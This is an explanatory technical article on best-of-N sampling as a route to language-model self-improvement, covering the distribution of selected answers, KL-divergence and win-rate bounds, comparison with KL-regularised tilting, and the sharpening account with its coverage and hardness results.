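# Best-of-N sampling as self-improvement: the sharpening account and its limits

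## How a model can improve by choosing among its own answers

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to the same prompt from a language model, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers then either return that answer to the user or train the model on it, so that the model gives similar answers on the first attempt. Both uses often raise accuracy, and neither needs new answers written by people. The source of the improvement is not obvious, especially when the model scores its own answers. According to one explanation, the sharpening account, the model could already produce the good answers but rarely did, and selection shifts probability onto them.

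### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$,

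$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, x).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the base model, which the program samples answers from, before any selection or any training on selected answers. The base model has a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers, one right and one wrong.

A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. The model's raw output for each candidate token $i$ is a number $z_i$, and the program divides these numbers by the temperature $T$ before it turns them into probabilities:

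$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches 0, where the program always takes the most probable next token.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer when that answer has less than half of the total probability. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer beginning with A has probability 0.2. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more probable first token, and ends with an answer of probability 0.2 instead of 0.36. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024),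 in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, proved that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer if that answer has more than half of the total probability.

### Drawing N answers and keeping one

In best-of-N sampling the program draws $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \, r(x, y_i),$$

where $r$ is the reward, the score that ranks the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as the typical range for N.

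If a model answers a question correctly in 5% of its attempts, then 50 independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The attempts have to differ, so temperature matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports the best temperatures for a small version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. The best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt per problem, and 0.8 with 100 attempts when any success among them counted. But a correct answer among the attempts helps only if the score picks it out.

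Returning the selected answer to the user requires generating N answers to every question. The developer can instead sample and select once over a large set of prompts, then fine-tune the model on the selected answers, a procedure known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This amortises the computation, because the model afterwards needs only one sample per question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by when they help. Extra computation at answer time helps with the current question, whereas amortisation helps only after a separate round of training.

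### Where the score comes from

The true reward measures what a developer wants from an answer, such as correctness. Sometimes a checker outside the model, such as a compiler, a set of unit tests or a proof checker, can test for this directly. Where no checker exists, developers use a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true one. Most often it comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements or on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A proxy can also be computed from the base model alone, in which case it is a self-reward. For example, developers can prompt the model to grade its own answers, use the probability it gives each answer, or take the final answer that most samples reach (majority voting).

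Chen and colleagues compared two of these sources on one task. They wrote 164 short Python problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and tested a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Choosing among 100 samples by the model's own average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, and choosing a sample that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. That last figure is a ceiling because the same tests both selected and graded the answers. The self-reward, average log-probability, achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain. Choosing by the summed log-probability of the whole answer instead of the average could be slightly worse than picking at random.

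The sources also differ in whether they bring in information from outside the model. Unit tests do, because they come from someone who knew what the function should do, and their results don't depend on the model's own judgement. External checkers like these therefore matter to the question of whether a model can learn to solve problems it could not solve before. A reward model also adds outside information, from the human judgements in its training data, but it can misjudge any particular answer. A self-reward adds no outside information, because the model is scoring its own answers.

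The word "self-improvement" alone does not show which case is meant. For example, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any loop that runs without continuing human supervision, even if the loop includes outside verifiers, reward models or a stronger teacher model.

### Early history, 2020 to 2022

The chatbot Meena, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), was an early example of selection by the model's own probability. It sampled 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and sent the most probable one. Later that year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a learned reward for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Earlier work had already trained models on this task with a reward learned from human feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected more than 64,000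 human comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which of the two a person would prefer. They used it mainly for reinforcement learning, but also to pick the highest-scoring of N sampled summaries.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a model 30 times larger. A verifier much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions still worked well, which the team took as a hint that the verifier relied on fairly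 coarse cues rather than checking the reasoning closely.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from returning the winning answer to training on it. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The team kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle. On a test of commonsense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. The method made one attempt per question, so it selected across questions rather than among N answers to the same one. It also took a good deal of outside information from an answer key, which the team used both to select reasoning and to restart progress when the model stopped solving new training questions. To restart it, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that would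 lead to it.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions without an answer key. They built on *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced majority voting over sampled solutions and suggested using the votes to make training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per training question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They kept every solution that reached the most common final answer, whether or not that answer was correct, and fine-tuned PaLM on those solutions. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems published by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy with a single solution rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. This is close to the 74.4% that PaLM had achieved by voting before fine-tuning, as we would expect from amortisation. Voting with the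 fine-tuned model then raised accuracy to 82.1%. This second rise is harder to explain by amortisation alone, because a model that had only learned to give its old majority answers would gain nothing from another vote.

### Use in 2026

Selection is now a routine part of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes repeated rounds of sampling, selection and fine-tuning as the way many production models are trained. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on long tasks for software agents, kept only the agent runs whose results passed every unit test, then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the remaining 40,820. The selection step is the same, but those runs came from a larger teacher model, Kimi K3, so the smaller model was not improving on its own answers.

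How much the step adds varies. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a three-stage training process for chemistry problems with and without its middle stage, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0% after the first stage to 42.8% with the full process, but only to 37.1% without the middle stage. A 27-billion-parameter model started at 79.0% and ended at 79.6% with the middle stage and 78.8% without it. The two models come from different generations, so size may not be the reason for the difference, but the stronger model had less to gain.

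Systems also select or filter at answer time. Google DeepMind (2026) described Aletheia, a mathematics research agent in which a verifier looks for flaws in candidate solutions. The verifier works in natural language, so its verdicts are less certain than a proof checker's. The agent runs on Deep Think, a reasoning mode that Google also sells to subscribers, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

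### The data-processing puzzle

The PaLM result is surprising because the model became much better at giving correct answers without being told which answers were correct. Improvement is expected when training uses unit tests or a stronger teacher.

A theorem of information theory seems to rule this out. The data-processing inequality concerns mutual information, written $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only by way of some data $D$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$. Nothing one does to the data can make it more informative about its source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output. Let $X$ be whatever makes answers to the task correct, $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds of training, and $D_t$ the answers it generates. The next model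 depends on $X$ only through the current one,

$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t).$$

Random sampling does not loosen the bound, since the random numbers carry no information about the task. An outside signal $S$, such as a test result, loosens it to $I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$, where the second term is the information the signal adds to what the model already contains. This term is zero for a self-reward, because a self-reward is a function of the model. Li and colleagues conclude that a self-reward loop can at best preserve the information the model has, and that in practice performance will degrade.

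The PaLM loop was arguably not quite closed, because people had written the training questions, and a question carries some information about the task even without its answer. That information explains at most part of the gain. When Huang, Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions the model had generated from ten real ones, single-solution accuracy still rose from 56.5% to 66.2%.

### Why selection can help without new information

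The inequality limits the information in a model, but accuracy can rise while that information stays the same or even falls. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to some question with probability 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over sixty different wrong answers. A single sample is right 40% of the time. But the correct answer is forty times as probable as any of the others, so a program that draws twenty samples and keeps the most probable one will almost always return it. This improves accuracy without adding any information about the world, because the model's distribution already favoured the right answer. So the prediction by Li and colleagues that performance will degrade does not follow from the inequality alone. It also requires assumptions about what information is lost in each round and whether that information mattered for accuracy.

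Huang, Block and colleagues point out that scoring an answer by its probability takes little compute, because a program only has to run the model over the text and multiply the token probabilities. But finding the most probable answer requires searching a set that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They show that this problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm solves every instance of it efficiently. The model's probabilities determine which answer is best by its own standard, but that answer is hard to find, and they describe it as a form of "hidden knowledge". Best-of-N sampling is a rough way to search for it, and training on the winners stores the results in the model. They call any process that shifts a model toward answers with a high self-reward "sharpening".

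Factoring a number several hundred digits long is a familiar parallel. The number completely determines its prime factors, so in the sense of information theory, anyone who has the number already has the factors. Finding them can still take an impractical amount of work, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory misleads here because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and they propose a measure of information that computation can increase. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games without learning from human games. AlphaZero is a good example of computation producing usable knowledge, but a weaker example of self-reward, since it could determine the winner exactly from the rules of the game.

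A self-reward offers no such guarantee. Suppose the model in the earlier example gave one wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the correct answer 0.3, with the remaining probability spread over other answers. A single sample would be right 30% of the time, but a program that kept the most probable of many samples would almost never be right. The search finds the model's most probable answer equally well in both examples. It helps only if the answers the model scores highly are correct, which Huang, Block and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

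## What best-of-N selection does to the distribution of answers

Best-of-N sampling replaces the base model's distribution over answers with a new one, which has an exact formula. To derive it, fix a prompt and suppose that no two answers have the same reward. Arrange the answers from lowest to highest reward along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a segment as long as its probability under the base model. Sampling from the base model is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N random points and returns the answer whose segment contains the rightmost point.

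The segment of an answer $y$ starts at $F(y^-)$, the base probability of scoring strictly below it, and ends at $F(y)$, the base probability of scoring at or below it. All N points fall at or to the left of $F(y)$ with probability $F(y)^N$. This includes the cases where all of them fall before the segment starts, so that a lower-scoring answer wins, and those cases have probability $F(y^-)^N$. Subtracting them leaves the probability that best-of-N returns $y$:

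$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F(y^-)^N.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation. The formula depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward or widening the gap between the best answer and the second best doesn't change the result.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a program draws four samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let C have the highest reward, followed by B and then A. A single sample scores at or below A with probability 0.5, at or below B with probability 0.8, and at or below C with probability 1. The program therefore returns A with probability $0.5^4$, B with probability $0.8^4 - 0.5^4$ and C with probability $1 - 0.8^4$.

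If the reward is instead the model's own probability, the order reverses and C has the lowest reward. Best-of-N then selects C only if all four samples are C, which happens with probability $0.2^4$.

| Answer | Base model | Best of 4, C ranked highest | Best of 4, ranked by the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3471 | 0.0609 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.5904 | 0.0016 |

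If C is the correct answer, the first reward raises accuracy from 20% to 59% and the self-reward lowers it to 0.16%. If A is correct, the self-reward raises accuracy from 50% to 94%. Both columns use the same model, samples and N, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking.

The probability of selecting a middle-ranked answer can rise at first and then fall as the number of samples grows. Under the first reward, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.39 with two samples, because B often beats A. It then falls to 0.35 with four samples and 0.03 with sixteen, as C turns up more often and beats B.

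### Having a good answer and choosing it

The 59% for C is also the probability that C appears anywhere among the four samples, since C wins whenever it appears. In general, if the base model gives a correct answer with probability $p$, N independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Averaged over a set of problems, this probability is called pass@N. For a single problem with small $p$, it is close to $Np$ until N approaches $1/p$, and it reaches 95% at about $3/p$ samples, which is 59 samples when $p$ is 5% and about 3,000 when $p$ is 0.1%. If $p$ is zero, the probability stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

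The accuracy of best-of-N is the chance that the samples include a correct answer multiplied by the chance of choosing a correct answer when they do. An exact checker makes the second factor 1. Picking a sample at random gives accuracy $p$ for every N, so the extra samples don't help. In the three-answer example, the four samples include C 59% of the time under either reward. When they do, selecting by the first reward always returns C, while selecting by the self-reward returns it about once in 370 times.

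An answer can't win unless the program draws it, so $\pi_N(y)$ is at most $1-(1-\pi(y))^N$, which is at most $N\pi(y)$. Best-of-N can therefore multiply the probability of an answer by no more than N, whatever the reward. This is why coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to good answers, matters so much. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by comparing the base model with a better distribution $\pi^*$:

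$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular correct answer, and the base model gives it with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$, roughly the number of samples needed to see that answer once.

A better selection rule would not remove the need for so many samples. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) show that this limit applies to any procedure that can only sample from the base model and score the samples. In the worst case, matching a distribution that gives some answers M times their base probability takes on the order of M samples, up to logarithmic factors, even when the reward is perfect.

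### How far the distribution moves

Most answers from a language model are long, and each exact wording has a tiny probability. The segments on the line are then so short that the difference between $F(y)^N$ and $F(y^-)^N$ is close to a derivative, and the formula becomes

$$\pi_N(y) \approx N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y).$$

Best-of-N multiplies each base probability by $N F^{N-1}$. The multiplier is N for the best answer and near zero for the worst. With N = 4, the median answer ($F = 0.5$) becomes half as likely, and only answers above $F = 0.63$ become more likely.

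The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence from the base model, the average of $\log(\pi_N(y)/\pi(y))$ over the answers that best-of-N returns. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. To compute it, let $u = F(y)$ be the position of the returned answer on the line. For a base sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For best-of-N it is the largest of N uniform numbers, which has density $N u^{N-1}$. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/N$, so

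$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

A second measure is the win rate, the probability that the returned answer has a higher reward than one fresh sample from the base model. The fresh sample and the N candidates are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The fresh sample has the highest reward with probability $1/(N+1)$, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$.

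| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Share of base samples whose answers become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 6% |

Neither formula depends on the reward or the model. Assigning each answer a random number as its reward would give the same KL divergence, and the same win rate if those numbers also decided which answer won. A win rate of 0.98 therefore shows that selection has worked on the reward in use, but it is evidence about the true reward only if the two rewards agree.

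### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers used $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues proved that for discrete answers it is an upper bound, and that the true value can be much lower. In their simplest case, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability $1/2^N$, so the probability of the better one approaches 1 as N increases. Because that probability at most doubles, the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing as N increases.

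The formula would be exact if the program returned the winning point on the line as well as the answer. Returning only the answer discards the point's position within its segment, and discarding detail cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. This is another form of the data-processing inequality, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses to extend the bound to other measures of divergence. When segments are long, several of the N points often fall in the same one. The extra points repeat an answer the program already has, so they move the distribution less than new answers would.

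In the three-answer example with C ranked highest, the true KL divergence is 0.56 nats and the formula gives 0.64. The win rate formula is also an upper bound when answers can tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate in the example is 0.77 instead of 0.80, and in the two-answer model it approaches 0.75 instead of 1 as N grows.

The size of the formula's error depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For N = 64 and answers no likelier than one in a million, the error is under 0.01 nats. But when N times the probability of the best answer is large, the error grows without limit. They tested Google's Gemma 9B with its own log-probability as the reward. On prompts whose answers vary little, such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula was already much too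 high at around 20 samples. Published comparisons that relied on it have therefore overstated how far best-of-N moves a model, and so understated how well it does for a given KL divergence.

### Comparison with the KL-regularised optimum

Developers also use reinforcement learning to raise a model's average reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty a model may drift far from its earlier behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Training then aims for the distribution $\mu$ that maximises

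$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward, an operation known as exponential tilting:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi_\beta$ is the unique maximizer of the objective. Solving the definition of $\pi_\beta$ for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\mu$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\mu$ equals $\pi_\beta$.

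*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that a very large $\beta$ leaves the base model unchanged, while a $\beta$ near zero puts all the probability on the highest-reward answer. Between these extremes, each tilted distribution has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence from the base model. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, tilting raises the base probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and renormalises them.

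Tilting depends on the size of the rewards, whereas best-of-N depends only on their order. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, raising the reward of C to 100 makes the tilted distribution return C almost every time (at $\beta = 1$) but leaves best-of-N unchanged. In the continuous limit, best-of-N is still an exponential tilt, with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, because the multiplier $N F^{N-1}$ equals $N e^{(N-1)\log F}$.

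*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares best-of-N's win rate against the base model with the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence. A distribution's win rate is its average value of $F(y)$, so the optimum tilts the base model with $F$ as the reward, which gives a distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{cF(y)}$ for some constant $c$. Best-of-N tilts with $\log F$ instead, but the difference in win rate is small. It is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N has a win rate of 0.667 and the optimum has about 0.676, and it shrinks as N grows.

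The result roughly holds in the three-answer example, even though its answers are far from continuous. Best-of-4 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, with a win rate of 0.773. The best distribution at the same KL divergence gives them 0.08, 0.30 and 0.62, with a win rate of 0.774. Other selection methods have a lower win rate at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues analysed a method that keeps sampling until an answer passes a fixed reward threshold. To reach a win rate of 0.80, it has to accept the top 40% of answers, which gives a KL divergence of 0.92 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. But it needs only 2.5 samples on average instead of four, so it is the better choice when saving computation matters more than staying close to the base model.

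These results concern win rate, which ignores how much better the winning answer is. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies average reward instead. It proves that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the KL-regularised optimum, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of earlier tokens, and that the reward is a sum of contributions from each token. Real language models satisfy neither assumption. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models in which earlier tokens affect later ones.

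Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks on randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it could be much larger but stayed below 0.5 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise found, using learned reward models, that the gain in true reward grows with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model in the same pattern under best-of-N and exponential tilting.

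When the size of the rewards is meaningful, *ExpBoN* (2026) makes best-of-N sensitive to it by adding exponentially distributed noise to each score before picking the highest. An answer with a slightly higher reward then wins only slightly more often, and as N grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches an exponential tilt instead of concentrating on the top answer. The KL divergence stays below $\Delta^2/2\lambda^2$ for every N, where $\Delta$ is the range of the rewards and $\lambda$ is the scale of the noise.

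A low KL divergence does not guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. Gui and colleagues compared several training methods on dialogue and summarisation and found large differences in response length that their KL estimates did not reflect. Some methods nearly doubled the average length to reach a win rate that another reached with little change in length. "Close to optimal" therefore refers only to the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and a developer may care about other quantities. The win rate in these results is also measured with the same reward used to select the answers. For a learned reward with some errors, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is still within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable win rate under the true reward, provided that N is well chosen, since too large an N can make the answers worse.

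### Why returns diminish

The compute needed for best-of-N grows in proportion to N, unless the developer trains the model on the winners, but the benefit usually grows much more slowly. Each new sample changes the result only if it beats all the earlier ones, which happens with probability 1/5 for the fifth sample and 1/65 for the 65th. In the table above, going from 4 samples to 16 adds 14 percentage points to the win rate, and going from 16 to 64 adds only about 4.

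Average reward follows a similar curve. Mroueh proved that if very high rewards are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, the gain in average reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is less than $\log N$, so the gain can grow no faster than $\sqrt{\log N}$. With normally distributed rewards, the best of 4 samples is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77, and the best of 64 is 2.34. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reaches a matching estimate by approximating best-of-N as an exponential tilt. The strength of the tilt, $1/\beta$, grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, so going from 64 samples to 4,096 makes it only about 40% stronger.

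The number of samples needed for a given shift per token grows exponentially with answer length. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, shifting the distribution by $\delta$ nats per token over an answer of $m$ tokens takes $e^{m\delta}$ samples. At 0.05 nats per token, a 20-token answer needs about 3 samples and a 200-token answer about 22,000.

The exception is a question that the model rarely gets right. While N is well below $1/p$, the chance of having a correct answer grows almost in proportion to N. If $p$ is one in 10,000, going from 64 samples to 640 raises that chance from 0.6% to 6.2%. At $p$ = 5%, it is already 96% with 64 samples. Beirami and colleagues give an example of five answers in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off early, then rises again when N nears 10,000 and the best answer starts to appear, so a developer who stopped at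 the plateau would miss it. But a rare correct answer arrives among hundreds or thousands of wrong ones, and best-of-N won't select it if the reward scores any of them higher.

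## The sharpening account: the model as judge of its own answers

In the sharpening account, the score that selects answers is a self-reward, which Huang, Block and colleagues define as a function of only the prompt, the answer and the base model. Sharpening moves probability toward answers with a high self-reward. At its limit, the model always returns an answer with the highest self-reward.

Their theory concentrates on the simplest case, the log-probability of the whole answer:

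$$r_{\text{self}}(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, x).$$

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The answer with the highest self-reward is therefore the most likely answer, written $y^*(x)$.

Other self-rewards fit the same definition. One is the log-probability divided by the number of tokens, which reduces the penalty on long answers. Another is the total probability of all texts that reach the same final answer, which majority voting estimates by counting votes.

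### Likeliest token by token and likeliest overall

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer, as a simpler version of the earlier example shows. Suppose a model writes answers of two tokens. The first token is $a$ with probability 0.6 or $b$ with probability 0.4. Three continuations of $a$ are equally likely, so each answer beginning with $a$ has probability 0.2. Only one continuation follows $b$, so the $b$ answer has probability 0.4 and is twice as likely as any other. Greedy decoding picks $a$ because it is the more likely first token, and ends with an answer of probability 0.2.

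Sampling at a low temperature has the same fault, because it sharpens each token choice separately. A temperature of 1/4 raises each token probability to the power 4 before renormalising, so the first token is $b$ with probability

$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4 + 0.6^4} \approx 0.16.$$

The power distribution instead raises the probabilities of whole answers to a power $\alpha > 1$:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

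At $\alpha = 4$ it gives the $b$ answer a probability of

$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4 + 3 \times 0.2^4} \approx 0.84.$$

The two methods start from the same model and move in opposite directions as the sharpening gets stronger.

| Power $\alpha$ | Probability of $b$, each token sharpened (temperature $1/\alpha$) | Probability of $b$, whole answer sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
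| 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Best-of-N sampling with log-probability as the reward also works on whole answers. It returns the $b$ answer whenever at least one sample is $b$, which has probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 0.92, with five samples.

The choice of self-reward can change which answer is selected even here. If the three $a$ answers are different wordings of the same solution, that solution has a total probability of 0.6 and wins a majority vote, while log-probability still selects $b$. Neither result shows which solution is correct.

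### When a model counts as sharpened

Huang, Block and colleagues use two tolerances to say how close a model has come to the limit. A model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened relative to the base model if

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where the outer probability is over the prompts of interest. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.4$, for example, the model has to give the base model's likeliest answer a probability of at least 60% on at least 90% of prompts. If several answers tie for likeliest, their probabilities count together. The definition does not mention correctness, so a model can meet it perfectly and be wrong on every prompt.

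A small $\delta$ matters less than it seems to, because greedy decoding finds the likeliest answer once that answer has more than half of the total probability. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. None of these is above 1, so each is at least as large as the product. If the product exceeds one half, so does the probability of every token in the answer. Each is then the most likely token at its position, so greedy decoding picks it.

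There is no such guarantee below one half, as the $b$ answer shows with its probability of 0.4. But a method only has to raise that answer's probability above one half. In the table, the power distribution already does this at $\alpha = 2$, so greedy decoding from a model with that distribution would always return $b$.

### Why the likeliest answer is hard to find

As mentioned earlier, scoring a given answer is easy, but finding the likeliest one is NP-hard in the worst case. To prove this, Huang, Block and colleagues construct a language model whose likeliest answer solves a known hard problem, max-cut. The task in max-cut is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The model has two tokens, +1 and −1, and writes an answer for a network of $n$ points as follows:

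1. Each of the first $n$ tokens puts one point into one of the two groups. The model chooses each by a fair coin flip, so all $2^n$ divisions are equally likely.
2. The next token is +1 with a probability that rises with the number of links the division cuts.
3. The last token is almost certainly +1 if the token before it was +1. Otherwise it is another coin flip.

Any answer that doesn't end in two +1s has a probability of at most half of $2^{-n}$. An answer that ends in two +1s can exceed this if its division cuts more than half of the links, and the proof ensures that such a division exists. The most likely answer is therefore a maximum cut followed by two +1s, so any program that finds it also solves max-cut. Yet drawing a sample from this model takes only coin flips and a count of the links, and scoring an answer is just as quick.

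This result describes the worst case, and ordinary questions may be easier. The constructed model spreads its probability over so many answers that even the most likely one has a probability of no more than $2^{-n}$. With 100 points, best-of-N would need about $10^{30}$ samples to have a good chance of drawing that answer. If the base model instead gives its most likely answer a reasonable probability, repeated sampling finds it.

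### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the likeliest answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

It is the earlier measure of coverage for the case where the better distribution always returns $y^*(x)$. To miss $y^*(x)$ on a given prompt with probability at most $\rho$, it is enough to draw

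$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\rho)}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}$$

samples. For the $b$ answer and a 5% chance of missing it, the formula asks for eight samples, slightly more than the six that would do. Over a whole set of prompts, the total number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$ in the worst case, for any method that can only sample answers and read off their probabilities.

A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. Suppose the most likely answer has probability 0.5 on nine prompts out of ten and one in a million on the tenth. The coverage coefficient is then about 100,000, even though five samples almost always include the most likely answer on each of the other nine. The tolerance $\epsilon$ in the definition of a sharpened model allows a method to fail on such prompts.

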